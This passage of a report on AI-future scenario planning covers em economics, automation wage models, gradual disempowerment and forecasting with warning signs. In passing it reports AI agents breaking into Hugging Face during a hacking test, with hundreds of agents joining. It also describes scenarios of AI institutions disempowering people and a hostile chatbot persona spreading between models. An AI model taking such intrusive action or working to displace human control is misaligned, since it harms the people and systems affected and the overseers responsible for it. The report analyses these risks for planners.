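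Running an illegal copy would also earn that $6. If a neighbouring country has no limit and its ems can work over a network, employers will hire them instead, and the wage will fall back towards $2. Hanson accepts that minimum-wage laws could raise pay and that strong global coordination could restrict copying, but he thinks the necessary surveillance would be hard to manage. The limit therefore faces the same problem as Assadi's agreements between states.

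### From speed to cities

Because pay is low, Hanson expects ems to work most of the time, perhaps 12 hours of each day as they experience it. Employers prefer the most productive minds, so most wages go to copies of about 1,000 people. "Spurs", copies made for a short task and then ended or retired, do much of the work, which cuts costs by a factor of two or three.

Hanson's argument about cities starts from the speed of light. His typical em runs at 1,000 times human speed. If a person reacts in a tenth of a second, this em reacts in a ten-thousandth, during which light travels 30 kilometres. A signal can therefore go 15 kilometres and back before the em notices a delay, and Hanson gives 15 kilometres as the limit for a natural meeting in virtual reality. Ems who work together need to be close, so they crowd into a few dense, hot cities, where cooling pipes fill about half the space.

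He estimates that the economy would double every few weeks, mainly because factories could produce workers as fast as they produce machines. He bases the figure on how long today's factories would need to duplicate their own mass, and on how growth has accelerated from one historical era to the next.

Some of these conclusions depend on many more assumptions than others. The 15-kilometre limit depends on little more than the speed of light and how fast the em thinks. Hanson's prediction that ems will tend to be married and religious assumes that the few people whom employers choose to copy will share the traits of productive people today.

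### Would employers copy people like us?

The economist Bryan Caplan criticized that last kind of prediction in Econlib (2016). He argued that if employers copy only a tiny, hand-picked group, they will pick the most "robot-like" people: humble workaholics with little personal life who never complain. Most of the book's details would then be roughly the opposite of the truth. In a second Econlib (2016) post, he called it silly to discuss ems' love lives and religion at all.

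Hanson partly agrees, since the ems in his book are workaholics. But he argues that minds are too complicated to change much, so ems are unlikely to lose any large human capacity completely, although they may have less interest in art, sex or parenting. This is a good answer to someone who expects engineers to remove romance from an em, but a weaker one to Caplan, because an employer doesn't need to alter anyone if she can find a brilliant worker who was never interested in romance. Whether such people would make the best workers is an empirical question, and surveys of ordinary employees may be a poor guide to the best thousand people in the world.

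In an undated Econlib post, Caplan reports that he and Hanson agreed almost completely about wages when they talked: humans could keep living well above subsistence, while a far larger population of intelligent machines earned only enough to keep running. Hanson expects humans to live off what they own, much as retired people do today. He expects humans' share of the world's wealth to fall but their total wealth to rise quickly.

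Caplan also complained in Econlib (2016) that Hanson should have spent far more time defending his basic assumptions against the alternatives. The most doubtful of Hanson's assumptions now is the order in which the technologies arrive. He judged that ordinary AI would be less than halfway to human-level ability when the first ems appeared. AI models can now do most of the software tasks METR set for them, and nobody has emulated a human brain. The book discusses faster progress in AI software, but as a variation on its main scenario.

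The wage calculation still holds after this change, because any worker that people can copy and run for $2 an hour would have the same effect. But the predictions about marriage, religion and clans of identical copies depend on the workers having human minds, so they no longer follow.

Other readers asked whether anyone would want this future. Future of Life Institute's *Robin Hanson on The Age of Em* (2016) quotes Hanson's defence that the book provides a "no-action baseline", which people can use to work out how to change the result. The reviewer also writes that ems would take over because humans chose to make the transition. Individuals in the example did choose to be scanned or to hire an em, but nobody chose a wage of $2.

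### Will there always be something too hard to automate?

Ems can do everything a person can from the start. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) study the period before machines reach that point, as they take over one task after another. They rank tasks by how much computing power a machine needs to do them, and assume that machines can do steadily harder tasks over time. In their model, doing more of one task only partly makes up for doing less of another.

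Automation affects wages in two ways. It raises output, which makes the remaining human work more valuable, but it also crowds people into fewer tasks. Labour stays scarce, and earns more than capital, as long as

K/L > Φ/(1 − Φ),

where K is the amount of capital, L the amount of labour and Φ the share of tasks that machines can do. Korinek and Suh's simulations start with 4.6 units of capital for each unit of labour, and with machines able to do 61 per cent of tasks. If the capital stock never grew, labour would stop being scarce once machines could do 82 per cent. If it doubled, that point would move to 90 per cent. Wages therefore depend on a race between automation and investment.

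They simulate four scenarios, which differ mainly in how many very hard tasks there are:

| Scenario | How automation proceeds | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | There is no hardest task, and machines take over 1 per cent of the remaining ones each year | They keep rising, while output grows by about 2 per cent a year |
| Baseline AGI | Machines can do everything after 20 years | They rise slightly, then collapse before machines can do everything |
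| Aggressive AGI | Machines can do everything after 5 years | They collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Machines take over many tasks quickly, but a long tail of hard ones remains | They collapse, then start to recover around year 9, once enough capital has built up |

A wage collapse here means that a unit of labour earns no more than a unit of capital, which would be a fall of about 64 per cent from Korinek and Suh's starting values. Output eventually grows by 18 per cent a year in the baseline AGI scenario. The model's single representative household owns all the capital, so it gets richer even as its wages fall. To find out whether most people would become poor, an analyst would need to add an assumption about who owns the capital.

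Even an endless supply of hard tasks doesn't guarantee good wages. The next table applies Korinek and Suh's formula for long-run wage growth to the values they chose for their simulations:

| Share of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year | Long-run growth in wages each year |
|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 2 per cent |
| 5 per cent | 10 per cent |
| 9 per cent | 18 per cent |
| 15 per cent | 6 per cent |
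| More than 18 per cent | None, after a collapse |

Faster automation is good for wages up to a rate of 9 per cent, beyond which investment can't keep up. The exact percentages are illustrative, but people who agree that some tasks will always be too hard for machines could still disagree about wages because they expect automation to proceed at different speeds.

Two extensions of the model have opposite effects on wages. If production also needs something in fixed supply, such as minerals, wages in the business-as-usual scenario peak after about 10 years and labour stops being scarce after 25. If machines also automate research, technology can improve fast enough to raise wages along with everything else. Korinek and Suh think both effects are likely but don't combine them in one model.

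They also let society reserve some jobs for humans, such as priest and judge. A government that wanted the fastest wage growth would start holding back automation in year 14 of the baseline AGI scenario. Wages would then keep growing, but the country would eventually give up almost all the output it could have had. The model has no rival country to take advantage of this restraint. Competing countries would find it very hard to keep giving up that much output.

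### A growth model run by one planner

In Korinek and Suh's main model, automation advances at a fixed pace, regardless of how much people invest in it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies AI trends, built a model in which investment affects the pace. *GATE* (2025) describes the model, which anyone can run online.

The model has three parts, which form a loop. Investment pays for chips and for research into better chips and algorithms, which together determine the amount of "effective compute". Effective compute determines how many tasks AI can do and how many digital workers are available to do them. The resulting output pays for consumption and further investment, some of it in AI.

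Users set the inputs, including how productive research is, how costly it is to expand chip production quickly, and how much compute full automation would take. They can also add a tax on hardware or a cap on the largest training runs. The model then produces yearly paths for world output, consumption, investment, the largest training run and the share of tasks AI can do.

A particularly useful input for comparing sudden and gradual scenarios is the number of tenfold increases in training compute between the start of further automation and full automation. Suppose AI can already do 10 per cent of tasks and full automation needs 10³⁶ calculations. With a gap of ten tenfold increases, AI can do 55 per cent of tasks at 10³¹ calculations. With a gap of five, it can still do only 10 per cent at that point, and the other 90 per cent follow over the next five increases. The smaller gap gives people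 much less experience of automation before it speeds up.

GATE's most important limit for this report's main dispute is that a single imaginary planner chooses all investment, aiming to give a representative household the most valuable stream of consumption. Epoch AI chose this design to avoid guessing how AI markets will be organised, and says the results may be a reasonable forecast if the key markets are competitive. But the planner counts benefits from research that a private company would ignore because they would go to its rivals. Users can switch on a correction that makes research look less rewarding to the planner, but they can't simulate two companies racing or one company holding back a model to protect its market. GATE also produces no wages, prices or interest rates.

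Leaving out the supply of training data could make GATE predict automation too early, and leaving out AI's contribution to research in other fields could make it predict growth that is too slow. GATE also treats displaced workers as either moving smoothly into other tasks or leaving the labour force for good.

Every run of GATE also assumes that enough compute would automate every task. Users can make the planner doubt this assumption, but it still holds in every run. GATE therefore fixes the answer to the question that matters most in Korinek and Suh's scenarios, which is whether some tasks will always be too hard to automate. Someone who uses GATE to generate a set of scenarios should write at least one more in which some tasks can never be automated.

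### Minds that sell off their own parts

Markets determine what survives as well as what things cost. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) asks what kinds of mind would remain if uploaded minds could copy themselves freely and competed for a long time. Like Hanson, he expects average income to fall close to subsistence because copies can multiply faster than any economy can grow, but he also allows for the possibility that people could take minds apart, which Hanson does not.

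In his first scenario, uploaded minds save money by outsourcing mental skills. One stops doing its own arithmetic and rents a specialised module, then does the same for language, and finally hires an "executive" module to make its personal decisions. A mind may prefer to do these things itself, as some people enjoy knitting their own cardigans, but more efficient minds outcompete it. The result could be a rich and technologically advanced society in which nobody is conscious. In his second scenario, the workers are conscious, but competition has removed humour, love, art and play, leaving only repetitive work.

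The incentive is the saving from each piece of outsourcing. The conclusion depends on the assumption that consciousness and enjoyment use more resources than they are worth once other designs are possible. Bostrom acknowledges that this could be wrong, since the most efficient unit could turn out to be roughly a human mind if a mathematics module works well only with a language module fitted to it. He sees no strong reason to be confident of that. He aims to undermine the belief that evolution will keep producing good results, and doesn't claim that these scenarios will happen.

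He also considers whether minds would keep music and jokes as a way of showing off. Peacocks grow large tails because only a healthy bird can sustain one, and people do many apparently useless things for similar reasons. But uploaded minds would not need to attract mates to reproduce, and an auditor could check their abilities directly. Some displays of this kind are also not worth having, since gang violence can serve the same purpose.

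A group can lose such a competition and still survive. Suppose conscious minds that enjoy life begin with half the world's wealth, and their wealth grows by 2 per cent a year while their competitors' grows by 5 per cent. After a century they are about seven times richer but own only 5 per cent of the total. If the owners of the other 95 per cent respect their property, they might still live well. Bostrom doubts that they could hold out in the long run, and thinks that if evolution is heading this way, only a single decision-making power at the top of the world order could prevent the outcome.

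### Institutions that no longer need people

Bostrom's scenarios depend on uploaded minds, but Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, apply similar reasoning to AI in existing economies, governments and cultures. They argue that these systems serve people reasonably well because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because the systems can't function without human work and thought. About 60 per cent of American output pays for labour, and consumer spending is about 70 per cent of output, so companies need people as both workers and customers.

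Ordinary competition would give firms the incentive to replace people. A firm that waits for human approval of every decision loses business to one that lets AI decide, and investors prefer firms that can expand by copying software. Young people have less reason to train for work that machines may soon do, so firms come to depend on AI sooner. Governments could come to rely on taxes on AI profits and then have less reason to keep their citizens educated, healthy and willing to cooperate.

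Culture would change in a similar way. A belief that ruins the people who hold it has usually limited its own spread, because their community weakens and the belief disappears with it. An idea that spreads between AIs doesn't have this limit. Kulveit and colleagues give the small example of "Sydney", the moody and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's chatbot adopted in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts became training data, and later models from other companies could take on the same character after a few lines of prompting.

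People would presumably object, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that the systems they would use to resist are also changing. For example, voters could ask the government to protect jobs, but companies that profit from AI could spend part of their growing wealth on influencing politicians and public opinion. In the milder outcome, people stay comfortable but lose influence. In the worse one, they can't afford land and energy that AI uses more profitably, and may not survive.

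The conclusion rests on the claim that deliberate control would fail once institutions stopped needing human labour. The best objection is that retired people do little paid work but still receive pensions and medical care, because they vote, own property and have legal rights. Hanson likewise says that we rarely kill or rob retirees, and that humans might be as safe among ems. The comparison is less reassuring for an AI economy, since workers protect pensioners partly because they expect to retire themselves. Hanson's ems would expect the same, but an AI system may not.

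*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) questions another step. It points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues, assume that technology keeps advancing without interruption while people lose power. That assumption needs an argument, because mass unemployment might, for instance, leave companies with too few customers or lead to laws that slow AI down while people can still pass them. Kulveit and colleagues partly answer the first possibility, since AI systems could themselves come to command much of the economy's spending.

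### Governments that live off machines

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) focuses on the people in charge. It compares the effect of AI to the resource curse, the tendency of countries that depend on oil or minerals to do worse at raising their citizens' living standards than countries with more varied economies. A government funded by oil has less reason to pay for schools. In his original essay, Drago argues that AI could do the same to any state or company, because its revenue would come from machines instead of people.

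Suppose a government spends £5,000 a year on a citizen's education and health. Halving this would save £2,500 but make her less productive, so she would pay £4,000 less tax. Even a selfish government would keep spending. If AI did most of the country's work, the same cut might reduce her tax by only £500, and the government would gain £2,000. But if the cut also angered voters, and ministers considered the risk to their jobs as bad as losing £3,000, they would see the cut as a £1,000 loss and keep spending.

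So the argument depends on elections and courts becoming too weak to replace the lost economic incentive. Norway is a partial counterexample. It was a stable democracy before it found oil, and its government still pays for good schools and hospitals, but it also still needs its people to work. When readers on LessWrong challenged the comparison between AI and oil, a reply in the discussion of *The Intelligence Curse* quoted the political scientist Terry Karl's view that economies and institutions shape each other. That supports the comparison but also the objection, since good institutions could change what a government does with its revenue from AI.

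In a summary of *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine treat the curse as avoidable and propose developing technologies that keep people economically useful, so that the powerful still have a reason to care about them. This is a sensible use of an argument about incentives, but someone has to pay for those technologies. If replacing a worker is more profitable than assisting her, a company will need a subsidy, a law or unusually patient investors to choose assisting her.

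### How to check a derived future

Readers can check the em calculation for errors more easily than a bare claim that AI will make workers poor. A reader who thinks an em will cost $30 an hour instead of $2 can put in that number. The wage in the example then falls only from $40 to $30, and the number of workers rises by a third.

The calculation also shows which disagreements matter. Suppose a critic thinks that halving the wage would create four times as many jobs, instead of twice as many. With free copying, there would be 400 million workers instead of 20 million, but the wage would still be $2. With a limit of 5 million workers, the wage would be about $18 instead of $8. Hanson and his critics could calculate these figures independently and get the same answers, even if they disagreed about whether anyone will ever build an em.

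Larger assumptions can also change the outcome, such as whether minds can be split into modules. Competition leads to Hanson's crowded cities of recognisable people if they can't, but could lead to Bostrom's society with no conscious beings if they can. Research on whether parts of different minds would work well together can help us judge which scenario to take more seriously.

The arguments about institutions are harder to check because nobody has measured well how much of a government's care for its citizens comes from needing their work. People who accept the same mechanism can still disagree greatly about the danger. Kulveit and colleagues call the risk substantial, whereas Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, treats the breakdown of democratic institutions as a tail risk, alongside the possibility of abundance and unprecedented freedom. Researchers could compare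 how governments treated their citizens before and after oil revenue replaced taxes. This comparison would only show what happens when a state needs its people less, because no state has yet been able to do without them.

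## Adding probabilities and warning signs

Checking incentives can remove scenarios that wouldn't last, but several may remain. The science ministry considering recruiting AI inspectors might still have a fast scenario, in which AI takes over AI research within two years, and a slow one, in which that takes a decade. To divide its money between preparing for one and the other, it needs to know roughly how likely each is. Climate researchers have argued about whether to assign probabilities to scenarios since the IPCC published its emissions scenarios in 2000.

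### The quarrel over the climate scenarios

The scenario writers deliberately assigned no probabilities, and the IPCC said that no scenario in the set was the most likely one or a best guess. Emissions depend on population, economic growth and technology, which interact in poorly understood ways, so the writers considered accurate prediction virtually impossible. The IPCC added that nobody can quantify the uncertainty from factors the analysts didn't know to include.

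The climatologist Stephen Schneider (2006), in *Climate Change*, objected to this because politicians choosing between spending on climate, housing and clean water need to know the odds of each danger as well as its consequences. A collision with a ten-kilometre asteroid would be catastrophic, but governments don't make it their main concern because the chance of one is about one in 100 million a year. Schneider put the chance of "nasty events" from climate change at one in two or more. He argued that if scientists refuse to give odds, politicians will guess what the scientists think.

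Users of the scenarios assigned their own probabilities. In 2001 two climate modellers treated 35 of the scenarios as equally likely in order to calculate the probability of different amounts of warming. Equal weights make the odds depend on how many scenarios people happened to write. If modellers produce ten versions of one storyline and two of another, the first storyline becomes five times as likely. When researchers later asked experts to compare possible ranges of emissions in 2100, the experts disagreed widely but clearly did not think the whole range equally likely.

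Schneider's own evidence on this point came from informal polls at his talks, where he asked audiences whether an egalitarian, sustainable world was more likely than a rich one that ran on fossil fuels and personal gain. Of the thousands who voted, no more than half a dozen thought so. His wording encouraged that answer, and ranking two scenarios doesn't give the probability of either. Schneider also conceded that any single scenario has, strictly speaking, a probability of zero, because it is one narrow path among countless others. A useful probability therefore has to cover a group of similar futures, which somebody has to define.

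Two of the scenario writers, Grubler and Nakicenovic (2001), replied in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* that researchers should study all the potential outcomes instead of guessing which was most likely. Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues (2004) defended this position more fully in *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers*. They described climate policy as a case of deep uncertainty, in which decision-makers don't know or can't agree on how the system works, how likely different inputs are, or how to value the results. In such cases, experts' probabilities may describe the world poorly, and officials will tend to believe the ones that suit their politics. People also tend to treat a printed probability as a fact about the future.

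Lempert and colleagues don't reject probabilities altogether. By comparing climate models with temperature records since 1856, researchers can estimate how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide. One such estimate, which Schneider cites, gives a 10 per cent chance that doubling atmospheric carbon dioxide would eventually warm the world by 6.8°C or more. Lempert and colleagues find these methods less convincing for economies and technologies, since the twenty-first century may differ from the twentieth as much as the twentieth did from the nineteenth.

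They prefer to start from a decision and ask how likely a bad outcome must be to change it. Suppose a flood barrier costs £10 million and would prevent £50 million of damage if the sea rises quickly, but none otherwise. Building it pays on average if the chance of a quick rise is above 20 per cent. Two experts who put that chance at 30 and 70 per cent can agree to build without settling who is right. If one of them says 10 per cent, however, they have to argue about the odds, and Schneider's objection applies again.

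The IPCC (2007) summarised the dispute over assigning probabilities to emissions scenarios and noted that every method requires judgement about how to weight the futures. Researchers have since taken both sides. *Using more realistic scenarios and assigning probabilities is not a robust basis* (2020) recommends looking for responses that work across many scenarios and leave room to change course. *Estimating the likelihood of GHG concentration scenarios* compares the emissions that standard scenarios require with simulations from four economic models. The results suggest that the highest-emission scenario, a world of rapid growth on fossil fuels, is unlikely after 2050. This would be useful to an engineer about to design everything for that scenario, although the estimate depends on the quality of the four models.

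### Whose choices can have a probability?

Emissions depend partly on what governments decide after reading scenarios. In *Does climate adaptation policy need probabilities?*, Dessai and Hulme (2004) consider such decisions largely unpredictable and see more promise in combining scenarios with conditional probabilities. For example, a climate scientist could estimate the chance of three degrees of warming if emissions follow a given path, without estimating how likely that path is.

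*Global-Change Scenarios*, from the US Climate Change Science Program, separates the decisions of a scenario's users from everyone else's. An engineer designing a harbour can't affect the world's climate policy, so she can assign probabilities to different possible policies. Negotiators who set that policy can't do the same, because their reasoning could become circular. If the writers of their scenarios assume strict limits and so leave out high emissions, the negotiators might conclude that strict limits are unnecessary, even though the low emissions depend on them. The science ministry can likewise estimate the chance that a hostile state steals an AI model, but it shouldn't put a probability on its own decision about whether to recruit the inspectors.

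Rivals' choices are harder to assign probabilities to because they depend on what each rival expects. In the game between two developers, when each would lose 100 in a disaster, a developer should wait for safety tests only if it thinks the other is at least 60 per cent likely to wait. Suppose both developers trust a forecaster who announces how likely each is to wait. Both will hurry if she says 50 per cent and wait if she says 80 per cent, so there is no correct figure for her to discover before she speaks.

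A milder version of this happened in the chip industry. Sarma and colleagues recall that Moore's Law began as an observation about how quickly chips were improving. Companies then used it to plan their research, and Gordon Moore came to see it as more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy. Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive could affect investment in the same way.

### How detail misleads

Even when it makes sense to give a scenario a probability, people are bad at judging it. A scenario with ten steps has the same weakness as a baseline with ten fixed features. If each step has an 80 per cent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole scenario has only about an 11 per cent chance, although a reader who checks the steps one at a time will find each of them likely.

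Adding detail to a story can never make it more probable, but it often makes it more believable. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested this on professional forecasters. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in the following year. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would suspend relations. The second group gave higher estimates, even though its scenario was only one of the ways the first group's could happen. The invasion gave people a reason for the break that they hadn't thought of themselves.

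Critics of scenarios can misuse the same arithmetic by dividing a story into 30 steps, giving each an 80 per cent chance and multiplying to get about 0.1 per cent. This is valid only if each estimate assumes that the earlier steps have happened. In AI 2027, for example, AI automates coding and then the choice of experiments. Someone who doubts the second step mainly because she doubts the first should find the second much more likely once the first has happened. If ten steps each have an 80 per cent chance but always happen or fail together, the chance of all ten is 80 per cent.

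Splitting a future into branches can also inflate the total probability people assign to it. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who has spent decades measuring the accuracy of political forecasts, describes experiments on this in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. When specialists broke Canada's possible futures, including the secession of Quebec, into more specific scenarios and judged each one, their probabilities added up to well over 100 per cent. Open-minded experts, who were usually the better forecasters, were more prone to this than experts who held to one big idea. They could see how each scenario might happen, so they raised its probability without lowering the others enough.

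A scenario team can guard against this by estimating the chance of the general outcome before discussing the routes to it. The probabilities of the routes, including one entry for all unlisted routes, should then add up to that figure.

People also make the opposite mistake and reject a general outcome because one route to it is unlikely. A reader of AI 2027 may doubt that Chinese spies will steal an American company's best model in February 2027. Her doubt gives her little reason to think the company's models are secure. An employee could leak one, a criminal gang could break in, or the spies could succeed in June. If there are ten independent routes with a 5 per cent chance each, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 40 per cent. A detailed scenario is usually an example of how something could happen, so the example can be improbable without refuting the general claim.

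### Questions that someone can answer next year

In *A Better Crystal Ball* (2021), the political scientist Peter Scoblic and Tetlock propose combining scenarios with forecasts by writing the scenarios first and then attaching clusters of short-range questions to them. The answers give planners an early indication of which future is on its way. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Issue Decomposition* explains why they combine the two methods. Forecasts get less accurate the further ahead they reach, and an organisation that tries to prepare for every scenario may be unable to act.

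Warning signs are observable events that planners name in advance. To see how a sign changes the probabilities, suppose the ministry thinks its fast and slow scenarios are equally likely. It chooses a sign that has a 60 per cent chance of appearing by December 2027 in the fast scenario and a 20 per cent chance in the slow one. Out of 100 imagined futures, 50 are fast, and 30 of those show the sign. The other 50 are slow, and 10 of those show it. If the sign appears, 30 of the 40 futures that remain possible are fast, so the fast scenario is now 75 per cent likely.

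The first row below describes this sign. The other two rows show signs that are less useful, again with invented figures:

| Sign by December 2027 | Chance in the fast scenario | Chance in the slow scenario | Fast scenario if the sign appears | Fast scenario if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI chooses most of the experiments at a leading company | 60% | 20% | 75% | 33% |
| Spending on data centres rises again | 95% | 90% | 51% | 33% |
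| A leading company dismisses all its human researchers | 4% | 0.5% | 89% | 49% |

Higher spending on data centres would make headlines but hardly change the odds, because it is almost as likely in the slow scenario as in the fast one. The dismissals would be strong evidence for the fast scenario, but they probably won't happen even then. On average, checking the first sign moves the ministry's estimate by 20 percentage points, the second by 2.5 and the third by less than 2.

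A second sign as strong as the first would raise the probability of the fast scenario from 75 to 90 per cent if it is separate evidence. If the second sign is only another newspaper's report of the same company announcement, the estimate should stay at 75 per cent.

An event can also be unlikely in every scenario. Suppose the ministry gives each of its two scenarios 45 per cent and keeps 10 per cent for futures it hasn't written. Something then happens that had a 2 per cent chance in either scenario. Nobody can say exactly how likely the event was in the unwritten futures, but if the chance was 20 per cent, the probability that neither scenario is right rises from 10 to 53 per cent. The ministry should then write new scenarios.

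### Asking experts what would change their minds

Planners still need a way to find good warning signs. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute tried one in *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024). They interviewed 21 experts and three "superforecasters", people with exceptional records in forecasting, and asked each for the probability that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They defined extinction as a fall in the population to below 5,000. They then asked for events that had at least a 10 per cent chance of happening and would change that probability substantially. Some of these events depended on earlier ones, so the researchers call the result a tree.

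The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions precise enough for an outsider to settle. Eight forecasters then estimated how likely each event was, and how likely extinction would be if the event did or didn't happen. Each forecaster's estimates have to be consistent. For example, a forecaster who gives extinction a 10 per cent chance, and would raise that to 20 per cent after an event she thinks 30 per cent likely, must lower it to about 5.7 per cent if the event doesn't happen.

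A question's score depends on both the likelihood of the event and the size of the change, as in the ministry's table. McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of their questions with the 10 AI questions that had attracted the most forecasters on two public platforms. Nine of the 13 scored higher than all 10. Among questions with answers due by 2030, those from the interviews were nine times as informative on average. The best question was whether AI will cause deaths on a large scale and the response will be ineffective. It scored 6.34 per cent of the maximum, while the best from the platforms scored 0.28 per cent. Another high-scoring question was whether, by 2030, AI systems will have done something like freeze the assets of at least 1 per cent of a country's people for more than a year.

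These scores are low even for the best questions, so no single event would come close to settling the matter. They also measure how far eight people, most of them sceptical about the danger, expect to change their minds, and nobody can check whether they do until the first questions resolve in 2030. An informative question isn't always a good warning. Mass deaths would teach forecasters a great deal, but a government would want an earlier sign. The ministry's inspectors take three years to train, so it needs a sign at least three years before they have work to do.

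Experts and superforecasters also seemed to value different signs, though the groups were small. Superforecasters learned most from questions about actual harm, while experts also put weight on tests of whether AI shares its developers' goals. So a ministry whose advisers disagree may need to track both kinds of sign.

### RAND's triggers in October 2026

Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments name events that would make them reconsider their plans, such as an AI system completing weeks-long software projects without help, or the automation of more than half of AI research. They say either event would mean revising the assumptions behind scenarios in which advanced AI is a long way off.

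The published evidence doesn't show that AI has met the first trigger. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR estimated that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completes about half of tasks that take a person about 16 hours, the longest its tests can measure. Two working weeks are 80 hours, so those tests couldn't have detected a system that met the trigger. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic estimated that the length of task AI can do doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, AI would go from 16-hour to 80-hour tasks in about nine months, or by around February 2027, counting from May 2026. But this projection assumes success only about half the time, which a ministry may not count as completing a project.

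Whether AI has met the second trigger depends on what counts as automated research. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that its Claude models led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. That is about half the threshold, at one company, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Anthropic had also said that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company adopted in May, so an official could conclude that it had passed the threshold by measuring code instead of who leads the work. The ministry's own threshold, which requires AI to run the research for six months with no human changing the plan, leaves much less room for conflicting interpretations.

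The second trigger may also be weaker evidence than it looks. Sarma and colleagues point out that AI companies might need more automation just to keep progress at its present pace. If so, the trigger would appear in the slow scenario too. They add that the companies hold the best data, and that their staff have reasons to emphasise how much AI contributes.

Their wider list of indicators went out of date quickly. Early in 2026 they described AI as well below expert level on FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and with limited ability to carry out complex security operations alone. By September, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, the test's owner had declared its hardest tier too easy to be useful. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. METR reported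 in August that about 700 agents had joined the attack. A government that reviewed its warning signs once a year would have missed both changes for months, which supports Sarma and colleagues' call for more frequent monitoring.

They are nevertheless wary of "trip wires" that would set off a fixed response. AI has already passed professional exams and other milestones that once seemed remote, and no single one changed policy dramatically. Thresholds are hard to define in advance, and people dispute what it means when AI crosses one. But if officials leave the response completely open, anyone whose plans a warning sign threatens can explain it away. The ministry could instead commit to a procedure. Within 30 days of a warning sign, for example, it would publish new probabilities for its scenarios and decide again how many inspectors to recruit.

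### Why forecasts about a policy can mislead

Sarma and colleagues also want forecasters to answer conditional questions, such as how AI would develop under different investment or diplomatic choices. Forecasting websites already have a format for this. *Metaculus introduces new conditional pair forecast questions* gives the example of two questions: whether the fortunes of Google's owner, Alphabet, will decline if Microsoft's Bing wins at least 5 per cent of the search market, and whether they will decline if it doesn't. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) uses pairs like this to link the question about extinction to four of the Forecasting Research Institute's best indicators.

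A conditional pair works well for a warning sign, because the sign only has to carry information. A policy also has to cause an improvement, and the two forecasts can't show whether it does. Suppose that AI technology is equally likely to turn out dangerous or fairly safe, that governments can partly tell which, and that inspectors cut the risk of a serious accident by a quarter in both cases:

| | Accident without inspectors | Accident with inspectors | Government recruits inspectors |
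|---|---|---|---|
| **Dangerous technology** | 40% | 30% | 80% |
| **Fairly safe technology** | 4% | 3% | 10% |

A good forecaster would give a 27 per cent chance of an accident if the government recruits inspectors and about 11 per cent if it doesn't. Both figures are correct, and they differ because governments mostly recruit inspectors when they have reason to be afraid. A minister who took the figures to show the effect of inspectors would wrongly conclude that recruiting them more than doubles the risk.

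The forecaster could avoid this by answering separately for dangerous and fairly safe technology, if she can tell them apart. She could also imagine that the government tosses a coin to decide whether to send inspectors. The chance of an accident is then 16.5 per cent with inspectors and 22 per cent without, which shows the inspectors' real effect. But forecasters may not take an imaginary coin toss seriously, and a government is unlikely to decide this way in practice. Once the government has decided, nobody can score the forecast for the option it rejected, so forecasters have less reason to think carefully about it.

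## Testing a plan against scenarios and incentives

A minister who wants to compare plans doesn't have to begin with forecasts of their effects. She can take each scenario as given and ask how every plan would do in it, without first agreeing how likely the scenarios are. Suppose the science ministry has three scenarios: AI takes over AI research slowly, it does so fast, or a hostile state steals a leading model. The ministry could wait, train 50 inspectors or train all 200. Officials score each result from 0 to 100, counting both the harm prevented and the money spent. These scores are invented:

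| | Slow | Fast | Theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Wait** | 90 | 20 | 10 |
| **Train 50** | 80 | 50 | 15 |
| **Train 200** | 60 | 55 | 50 |

Regret is how much worse a plan does in a scenario than the best plan for that scenario. Waiting scores 20 in the fast scenario, where training 200 inspectors scores 55, so waiting has a regret of 35 there. The last column below gives each plan's average score if the slow scenario has an 80 per cent chance and the others have 10 per cent each:

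| | Regret: slow | Regret: fast | Regret: theft | Worst regret | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Wait** | 0 | 35 | 40 | 40 | 75 |
| **Train 50** | 10 | 5 | 35 | 35 | 70.5 |
| **Train 200** | 30 | 0 | 0 | 30 | 58.5 |

Training 200 has the smallest worst regret, but waiting has the best average by a wide margin. The choice depends on how far officials trust the 80 per cent estimate. If the two dangerous scenarios split the remaining probability equally, waiting has the best average when the slow scenario is more than 64 per cent likely. Training 50 is best between 50 and 64 per cent, and training 200 is best below that.

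The plan with the smallest worst regret can change when the team adds or removes a scenario or another plan. If the team had left out the theft scenario, training 50 would have had a worst regret of only 10 and would have come first. Adding a plan that nobody would pick can also change the result. Suppose somebody proposes closing the ministry's AI office and spending the money on hospitals, which would score 100 in the slow scenario and 0 in the other two. This raises the worst regret of training 200 to 40, so training 50 now comes first with 35. A regret table is therefore more useful for finding where each plan fails than for picking a winner.

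### Letting a computer look for the failures

Robust decision making extends this comparison to far more than three futures. Lempert and Popper trace it to RAND in the early 1990s, when they were studying climate change and eastern Europe's move from communism to market economies. Their colleague Steve Bankes was studying how imperfect computer models could help a government prepare for the next war instead of the last one. *Shaping the next one hundred years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) sets out the method for long-term policy.

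People first propose a plan, then use a computer model to work out how it would do under hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions, without treating any combination as the best guess. Next, software searches for the conditions that the failures have in common, a step called scenario discovery. People use these findings to revise the plan and repeat the process. The goal is a plan that does acceptably well in most futures, even if it isn't the best plan for any of them.

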